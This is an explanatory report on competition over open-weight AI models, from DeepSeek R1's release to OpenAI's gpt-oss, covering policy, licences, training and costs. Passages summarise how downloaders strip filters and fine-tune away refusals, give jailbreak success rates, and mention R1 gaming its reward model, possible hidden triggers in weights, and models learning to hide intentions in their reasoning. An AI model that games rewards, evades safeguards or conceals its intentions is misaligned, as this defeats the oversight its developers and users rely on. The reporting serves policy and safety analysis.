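# Competitive pressure toward open weights after DeepSeek R1

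## Open weights and the argument over releasing them before 2025

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A closed model stays on servers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can only send it requests. Most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) have been closed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong model. Within seven months, OpenAI had released its first open-weight language models since 2019, and the US government had made open models a policy goal.

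That sequence looks like a race to open, in which each developer's release makes further releases by its rivals more likely. Competition could also discourage releases, because a developer may feel less need to give away its own model once another has released a good free one. Judging between these two possibilities takes some knowledge of what a release involves and what American companies and officials thought about it before R1 appeared.

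### What a downloader can do

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It turns the user's text into tokens, represents them as numbers, and passes those through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which is far too much for a home computer, but a university or mid-sized company can rent servers to run the model.

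Users of a closed model never receive this file. They send text to the provider and get text back, so the provider can filter requests, block answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Withers (2024) pointed out in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that someone who downloads a model can generally strip such safeguards easily. The filters are separate from the model, so a downloader can run it without them. Refusals are slightly harder to remove. Developers produce them by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The fine-tuning of the time mostly taught a model to decline requests without removing the underlying knowledge. A downloader can fine-tune the model to answer those requests at low cost, then share the altered copy.

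People also get closed models to misbehave through cleverly worded prompts, but the provider of a closed model can respond. OpenAI told the US government that it and Microsoft had found and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, reported this in *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open models. But the chapter also points out that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available.

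Legitimate users want the same freedom that worries security analysts. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internals, and a firm that has built a product on the model can keep using it even if the developer retires it.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they have released them. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a file down, but people who already have copies can share them elsewhere. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B without any approval process, over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol with no central server to shut down. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a year after release, the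 developer can publish a safer version but cannot force anyone to switch to it.

Mixtral was also a mixture-of-experts model, a design that many large open-weight models have since shared. Each layer of such a model holds several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time, so it processes each token with only about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights. This reduces the computation needed, but anyone running the model still needs enough memory for all the weights.

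A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, usually by rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. It hid the raw chain of steps from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The worry was distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation needs no access to weights, so secrecy about weights protects a closed model only in part. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a commentary of November 2024, cited the habit that Alibaba's Qwen models had of telling users they were Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. (That is suggestive at best. Plenty of text written by Claude is on the open web, and some could have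 got into the training data by accident.)

### Licences

The licence determines what a downloader may lawfully do. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, lets anyone use, change and sell the work so long as the copyright notice stays attached. Apache 2.0, which Mistral chose for Mixtral, is nearly as permissive. It adds an explicit grant of patent rights and requires people who redistribute modified files to mark them as changed.

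Meta's own licence for Llama allows most commercial use free of charge, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. In practice, this excludes a few of Meta's largest competitors. The licence also bans a list of harmful uses. Earlier versions forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta allowed this if the resulting model's name began with "Llama". Restrictions on how people use the model are hard to enforce against someone running it in private.

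The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* explains that, under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the developer of an "open source" model must be open about the training data and method as well as let people download the model for free. A fully open model comes with its weights, data, code and training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, makes fully open models, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek do not. In much of the policy debate, people nonetheless use "open source" for any model with downloadable weights.

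### Who published weights in 2024, and why

OpenAI's last open language model before 2025 was GPT-2. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. This was an early case of restraint, meaning a decision to withhold, delay or limit a release because of risk. Two graduate students published their own reconstruction of the full model in August, which was also an early case of a rival releasing a model before the developer that had held it back. OpenAI said it released the full model because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

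OpenAI switched from publishing weights to selling access with GPT-3 in 2020. It explained that the revenue would pay for research, that few customers could run so large a model themselves, and that a hosted service let it act against misuse. Between then and 2025, it published weights for some other kinds of model, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but not for any language model. Anthropic never released any weights. Both companies depend on revenue from subscriptions and metered use. If either published its best model, any cloud company could offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it, without having paid to train it. Both companies therefore had safety and commercial reasons to withhold weights, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each counted.

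Meta earns its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that giving Llama away cost the company no sales because it did not sell access to models. He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers who built on Llama to improve the tools and lower costs for Meta too. By the end of 2024, Llama was the leading American family of open models. Google and Microsoft also released weights, but Google kept its strongest models, the Gemini line, closed.

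Mistral shows how the calculation can change inside one company. It had published the weights of its flagship models until February 2024, when it kept Mistral Large behind an online service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Withers read this as a sign of things to come. Training costs were heading past a billion dollars a model, he argued, and few developers could afford that and then give away the means of earning it back. He also expected growing secrecy about methods and data to make catching up harder, and so thought open models might fall further behind closed ones. (In July 2024 Mistral did publish the weights of Mistral Large 2, for research use, one day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Timing that close says little about motive, since neither model can have been prepared overnight.)

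### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models with public weights. NTIA requested public comment, received 332 replies, and published its answer in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

NTIA's analysis rests on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible. If a search engine already turns up the same dangerous instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models and greater than the risk from smaller models and non-AI technologies. When the question was whether to restrict a future release, the risk also had to exceed that from models whose weights were already public, because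 no restriction can recall those weights.

Because marginal risk is measured against models already public, one developer's release affects the case for another's. Suppose a company is considering a release and a rival then publishes an open model of about the same capability. The marginal risk of the company's own release drops, perhaps close to zero, though its model has not changed. If the company goes ahead, another can reason the same way about that release. Each release may add almost no risk, but if the models improve a little every time, the total risk can rise substantially without any single release appearing to be the cause. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one, but it did not offer a way to add up the small increases.

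From the evidence available in mid-2024, NTIA could establish little marginal risk from open weights. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than a determined person could find on the internet, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, since attackers already had free tools. These judgements were about models far weaker than today's, and NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

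So NTIA advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for the time being. It said officials should gather evidence on capabilities, including how long open models take to match closed ones, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold is crossed. Restriction by one country also looked to be of limited use, because the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models let their developers publish the weights.

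The agency acknowledged two problems with the plan. The government lacked the staff and expertise to do the monitoring, and proof that a kind of model was too dangerous to publish might arrive only after somebody had published one. The advice to measure the lag between closed and open models partly addressed the second problem, since the most advanced closed models give some warning of what will be downloadable months or years later.

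### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's last major act on AI followed the same logic. On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the White House announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. The White House stressed in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the control applied to advanced closed models and did not hinder the publication of open ones. In the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the detailed conditions for data-centre operators exempt the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

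ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, sets out how the control worked. A closed model came under it if its developer had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. Sending such weights abroad required a licence, which the government would presumptively grant for a list of allies and refuse for everyone else. Published weights fell outside because US export law does not cover published technology at all. Closed weights fell outside too if training had taken fewer operations than the most compute-intensive open model. Writing C for the operations used to train a closed model and C_open for the largest figure among published ones, the control applied when

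C ≥ max(10^26, C_open).

The threshold could therefore only rise. An open release large enough to raise it would have permanently freed every closed model below the new threshold from the controls. This made sense, since there is little point in guarding a closed model when an adversary can download a larger one. Oddly, though, an American company with a very large model could have published the weights worldwide without a licence, but would have needed one, and probably been refused, to send them to a single customer in India.

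The rule's threshold, however, was based on training computation rather than capability. Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold, so C_open had no effect when the rule appeared. R1 would not have changed the threshold either. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth of the threshold. A strong model trained with little computation could therefore change what adversaries could download without changing which models were controlled.

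Nobody had to comply with the new licence requirements, which were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule's legal status long remained unclear, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 decision by Congress's audit office, found that it was still formally in effect. The department's export-control bureau rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts removed.

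### Calls for American open models in 2024

Calls for the United States to lead in open models were published well before R1, so their prominence afterwards does not by itself show that R1 had an effect. Just Security's *Open Source AI*, which CNAS also carried on 6 June 2024, described Western leadership in open models as a national security imperative. It argued that export controls and exclusion from Western technology had pushed China towards open source, where it could shape the infrastructure other countries build on. Western limits on open models, it argued, would help China do this. It called for changes to government procurement, funding incentives and international agreements on open development.

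In its July report, NTIA made a milder version of the case. It listed wider foreign adoption of American models as one benefit of public weights, arguing that countries able to use those models would have less reason to build their own or adopt a rival's.

The argument intensified in November, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by pressing for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have let the government block open-weight releases. On 7 November, CNAS carried a commentary on winning the open-source race that replied to McCaul. It noted that the Llama model dated from early 2023 and that China now had domestic models at least as good as American open ones. It argued that policymakers should instead ask whether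 the world would come to rely on American or Chinese open models. As evidence that China was gaining, Just Security cited the Chinese models in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and their growing use in poorer countries, though it gave no figures for that use.

Views within CNAS differed. In April Withers had told NTIA that public weights do not particularly favour the United States, since everyone can use them, and that countries with weaker models gain the most. Public weights also let Chinese laboratories obtain models that American chip controls were meant to stop them from training. He suggested encouraging releases near or slightly ahead of the Chinese level and discouraging releases of the most advanced American systems for as long as the American lead lasted. On that view, a better Chinese open model is a reason for the United States to publish more.

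## DeepSeek R1 and the first American reactions, January to March 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a better Chinese open model, on 20 January 2025. The Hangzhou company had grown out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and few people outside the field had heard of it. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download the weights under the MIT licence. People without the hardware to run the model's 671 billion weights could use a free chatbot or pay for hosted access at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1.

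DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made them by distillation, fine-tuning models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples it had generated with R1. The smallest could run on a laptop. The MIT licence did not fully cover these models, which follow the Apache 2.0 or Llama licence of the model each was built on, according to a listing by the software company Modular. DeepSeek also changed its terms to let customers train their own models on R1's outputs, whereas OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' outputs to train competing ones.

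The notice called R1 "fully open-source". DeepSeek did publish a detailed paper on the method, but not the training data.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Developers had usually improved a model's reasoning by training it to imitate worked solutions written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this limited models, so they first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, without it. They started with V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek's V3 model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check.

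For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. A program then scored the attempts by comparing mathematics answers with the known ones and running code against a set of tests. Attempts earned a separate reward for following the format, but none for the quality of their reasoning.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, the attempt's "advantage" is

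A_i = (r_i − mean of all 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and only the accuracy reward counts (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of right attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far a single update can move the model. If the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The main alternative to GRPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well each attempt is going. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves a lot of memory.

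DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers got much longer, and it started to check its work and go back over mistakes, though nobody had trained it on examples of how to do so. DeepSeek qualified this last point by noting that V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including other people's written-out reasoning, so the reinforcement learning had existing reasoning patterns to select from.

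R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and went through four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
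3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the mixture, about 800,000 examples in all.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests.

No program can check whether a letter is well written, so in the last stage DeepSeek also used reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people would find helpful or safe. It used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because, over more steps, the model learned to score well with the reward model while its real performance fell.

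### Scores and cost

DeepSeek later revised the paper for *Nature*, which published it in September 2025 after peer review. The supplement, the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
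| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and competitive programming but trailed it on science and factual recall. The o1 scores come from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. DeepSeek also acknowledged that its filters could have missed reworded test questions in the training data. But on the 2025 AIME, held after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%, so memorised questions cannot explain much of the result. On 24 January, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot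 Arena's ranking of users' votes, corrected for length and formatting. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor to o1, called o3, in December.

The $5.6 million cost figure that circulated in January was for training DeepSeek-V3, not R1. DeepSeek calculated it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of chip time used for training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American export rules. The report expressly excludes the cost of earlier research and test runs.

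R1's own training was an additional cost, and DeepSeek gave no figure for it until the *Nature* version. At the same assumed rent, R1-Zero cost $202,000, the creation of fine-tuning data $10,000 and R1 itself $82,000, for a total of $294,000. The R1-Zero and R1 runs used 512 chips each, for about 198 hours and 80 hours. Someone starting from nothing would therefore have needed about $5.9 million of chip time for the final runs alone. Neither total includes salaries, failed experiments or the price of buying the chips. On these figures, anyone who already had a good base model could add o1-level reasoning for less than a tenth of what the base model had cost.

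### What the published weights added

On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. VentureBeat attributed the fall to DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $5.6 million. A closed model of equal skill could have caused much of the loss, because investors were worried about how many chips AI companies would keep buying, and the DeepSeek app that topped Apple's download chart ran on DeepSeek's own servers. Cheap training and open weights were not enough by themselves, since V3 had offered both in December and markets had hardly moved. R1 added reasoning at the level of OpenAI's best public model and an app the public could try.

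Because R1's weights were public, other companies could run the model themselves. Microsoft (OpenAI's largest investor), Amazon and the American search company Perplexity soon offered it from their own data centres, so customers who refused to send data to China could still use it. Public weights also meant that the US government could not remove R1 from the American market by blocking DeepSeek's service, and that DeepSeek could not withdraw the model or dictate its price.

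Users could also change the model. R1 avoided questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In February Perplexity fine-tuned it to answer them and published the altered weights as R1 1776.

R1's training method spread too. OpenAI had kept o1's training and raw reasoning secret, whereas DeepSeek published a description of R1's training and let users read its whole chain of reasoning. Researchers could check the published scores by running the tests themselves. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another". The distilled models suggested that reasoning skill could be transferred cheaply to other models.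 A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on R1's outputs with no reinforcement learning of its own, solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for ordinary chat.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the right lesson was that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. He said DeepSeek had built on other people's published work, and now everyone could build on DeepSeek's. He was defending his employer's strategy, but the distilled Llama models support his point about building on published work.

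OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, in breach of its terms. Fortune (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, expected the leading American companies to take steps against this practice, known as distillation, over the following months. In its revised paper, DeepSeek said that V3-Base learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added any such answers on purpose. This account covers only the base model's training data, and outsiders cannot check it without that data. If OpenAI was right, its closed models were helping to produce a free competitor, which would be a reason to guard their outputs more closely whether or not it released their weights.

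### Early safety tests

R1 did badly in the first tests of its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. At the end of January, the networking company Cisco reported that R1 had blocked none of 50 harmful prompts. The older Llama 3.1 405B had failed to block 96% of them, and an early version of o1 had failed to block 26%.

DeepSeek's own results, in the *Nature* supplement, are similar. When its testers asked harmful questions plainly, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them, not much worse than GPT-4o's 22.0%. Jailbreaks raised R1's figure to 85.9%, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o and 12.1% for o1. DeepSeek's hosted service runs an external filter over suspicious conversations, and with it on, R1's figure dropped to 4.3%. The American models had their makers' filters on throughout, so comparing them with unfiltered R1 is unfair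 to R1 as a model, but the unfiltered figures do describe what people get when they download R1, because the download doesn't include the filter.

Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, though that rating holds only for plain questions. They acknowledged that fine-tuning could weaken its protections further, and that better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable. The jailbreak rates do not capture that second danger because they measure only how often a model complies. Estimating R1's marginal risk would have required finding out whether its answers helped a criminal more than Llama's did.

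### Altman's answer on Reddit

On 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five colleagues took questions on Reddit about the company's new o3-mini model. One user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing it, and that he personally thought it had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed to find a different open-source strategy (Sherrer, 2025, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*). He added that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and that it was "not our current highest priority". Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said that OpenAI had released models before and was considering releasing more, but had made no final decision.

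Altman gave a personal opinion, reported a disagreement and promised nothing. Neither the question nor his answer mentioned DeepSeek. News reports made the connection. Fortune ran an Agence France-Presse story, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), with a headline describing OpenAI as needing a new strategy "after DeepSeek shock". The timing makes the connection a reasonable guess, but Altman wrote that discussions were already going on, without saying when they had begun, and the case for open models was familiar inside the company long before January.

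Asked elsewhere in the session whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models, Altman called R1 "a very good model" and said that OpenAI would produce better ones but keep "less of a lead" than in earlier years. When another user asked whether OpenAI would let people see its models' reasoning, he replied that it would soon show a much more helpful and detailed version, with "credit to r1 for updating us". About a week later, OpenAI began showing fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, though it still held back the raw text. This is the best evidence from those weeks that R1 made OpenAI more open, but it concerns access to reasoning, not weights. OpenAI did not release gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, until August.

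### Moves to keep Chinese AI out

Many officials reacted to R1 by trying to limit the use of Chinese models. The mildest measures were bans on government devices. NASA blocked the DeepSeek app over "security and privacy concerns", Texas barred it from state devices on 31 January, and Australia did the same for its federal government a few days later. In February two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to ban it from all US federal devices. These measures mainly targeted the app, which sends what users type to servers in China, where the authorities could demand it. Running a copy of R1 on an American server avoids that risk.

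Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went much further. His bill of 29 January, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would have banned the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It defined these as anything that could contribute to AI capabilities, with no exception for published work. TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would make it illegal for Americans to download R1. Wilfully violating the import ban would have carried the penalties of US export law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill would also have barred Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies and universities, with fines of up to $100 million for organisations that did.

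In his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley said he wanted to cut China off "from American ingenuity", and his office presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek. The bill would have banned exports of AI technology to China as well as imports from it. Read literally, it could have stopped Meta from publishing another Llama model, because anything on a public website can be downloaded in China. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would stifle American research and weaken the technical dominance that Hawley meant to protect. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and AGORA lists it as not enacted.

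On 13 March, OpenAI submitted its own proposals to the White House, which was collecting comments for a national AI plan. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote that R1 was noteworthy as a gauge of the competition with China, not for its capabilities, which were "at best on par with several US models". He described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", but cited no evidence of state control in the submission. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could order the company to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required it to hand over user data. He also claimed that DeepSeek's models were more likely to help with identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and linked to Cisco's blog post as the source.

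The proposed ban was narrower than some headlines suggested. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy American chips, and OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier. In exchange, data centres there might have to meet security conditions, possibly including a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violate privacy or create risks such as the theft of intellectual property. In *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, Wiggers (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether "models" meant DeepSeek's hosted service, its downloadable weights or both, and that the weights contain no mechanism for sending user data to China. OpenAI then clarified that it was not asking to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek's.

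The fear of manipulation, unlike the privacy complaint, could apply to downloaded weights too, because a developer could in principle train a model to behave badly in particular circumstances, and testers might not find the trigger. Lehane offered no evidence that DeepSeek had done this. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, accused OpenAI of playing "the geopolitical card" to get a competitor banned, as others had done with Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI stood to gain from a ban, because data centres that could not run R1 would have one fewer cheap alternative to its service, and it would have less reason to offer a free model of its own.

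But Lehane also argued for open American models in the same document. He called the choice between open and closed AI "a false choice" and said the country needed both. He argued that making open models readily available to developers in friendly countries would strengthen the American position, and that any controls on weights should help American models spread ahead of Chinese ones.

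## How OpenAI came to release gpt-oss, March to August 2025

In January 2025, Sam Altman told Reddit users that a new open-source strategy was not OpenAI's highest priority. On 31 March he announced on X that the company would release an open-weight language model with reasoning abilities in the coming months, its first since GPT-2. OpenAI was not short of money or customers when it changed course. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, pointed out that it had just raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, the largest funding round by any private technology company to that point, and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

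### Consultations and two delays

Altman wrote that OpenAI had been thinking about an open-weight model for a long time but had put other work first. In February he had run a poll on X, asking whether people would rather have a small model at the level of o3-mini or the best model OpenAI could fit on a phone. The o3-mini option won narrowly. In March he invited developers to fill in a form and attend feedback sessions, first in San Francisco and then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said startups and developers had been asking to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, adjust response speed, run models on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

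The release then slipped twice. On 10 June Altman moved it from June to later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. He did not say what it was. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed the release so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, reminding readers that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, this second postponement was indefinite.

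The July delay was a clear case of restraint, though it lasted only about three weeks. On the day Altman announced it, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Two weeks later Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking, a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model. There is no good evidence that either release affected OpenAI's timing, but OpenAI later used both models to argue that gpt-oss was safe to publish.

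OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. The larger one is roughly as capable as o4-mini, which OpenAI replaced in ChatGPT, along with o3, when it launched GPT-5 two days later.

### The two models

Both are text-only reasoning models with a mixture-of-experts design. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their sizes:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
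|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active weights per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128, of which 4 are active | 32, of which 4 are active |
| File size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory needed | one 80 GB chip | 16 GB |

The files are small because OpenAI stored most of the weights in a 4-bit format. Every group of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so these weights take up an average of 4.25 bits each. At the more usual 16 bits, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes and need several chips. A good laptop can run gpt-oss-20b, while R1 needs a large server. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an independent evaluation, found that gpt-oss-20b used 2.6 times less energy per completed response than gpt-oss-120b.

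Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, about three-quarters of the chip time that DeepSeek reported for V3. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the training would cost about $4.2 million. Like DeepSeek's figure, this excludes the research behind the final run. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) quoted Altman calling the release "the result of billions of dollars of research".

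OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a usage policy. In March, Altman had promised not to do "anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, a criticism of Meta's Llama licence, and OpenAI imposed no such limit.

Users can also read the models' full chain of reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in its own products since o1. OpenAI said it had avoided training the models to make their reasoning look acceptable, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. It hoped outside researchers would use the raw reasoning to develop ways to monitor models. Competitors could also collect the reasoning and train their own models on it.

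### Scores against closed and Chinese models

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described gpt-oss-120b as close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests and gpt-oss-20b as similar to o3-mini. The larger model beat o4-mini on health questions but was worse at recalling facts. It averaged 81.3% on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, compared with 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3.

OpenAI published no such comparison with Chinese open models. At the press briefing, Goldman reported, the company said it would leave that to others. DeepSeek's published scores for the original R1 allow a rough one:

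| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 95.8% | 92.1% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5% | 91.7% | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.1% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 62.4% | 60.7% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 44.4% | 34.2% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 16.8% | 6.7% | 30.1% |

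Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. For example, DeepSeek reported a score of 70% for R1 on AIME 2025 in May and 75% in the later *Nature* supplement. gpt-oss-120b has about a sixth as many weights as R1 but scored much higher on mathematics, science and bug-fixing. It was much worse at recalling facts, as smaller models usually are, and answered 78% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly instead of declining to answer.

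By August, however, R1 was no longer the strongest Chinese open model. DeepSeek's May update, R1-0528, had scored 87.5% on AIME 2025 and 81.0% on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba had released Qwen3 Thinking 11 days before gpt-oss and reported scores of 92.3% and 81.1% on those tests, close to gpt-oss-120b's. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, ranked gpt-oss-120b as the most capable American open-weight model, with 58 points, but R1-0528 scored 59 and Qwen3 Thinking 64. Overall, gpt-oss-120b did not surpass the leading Chinese open models, though it matched them on some tests and was more efficient.

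### What OpenAI withheld

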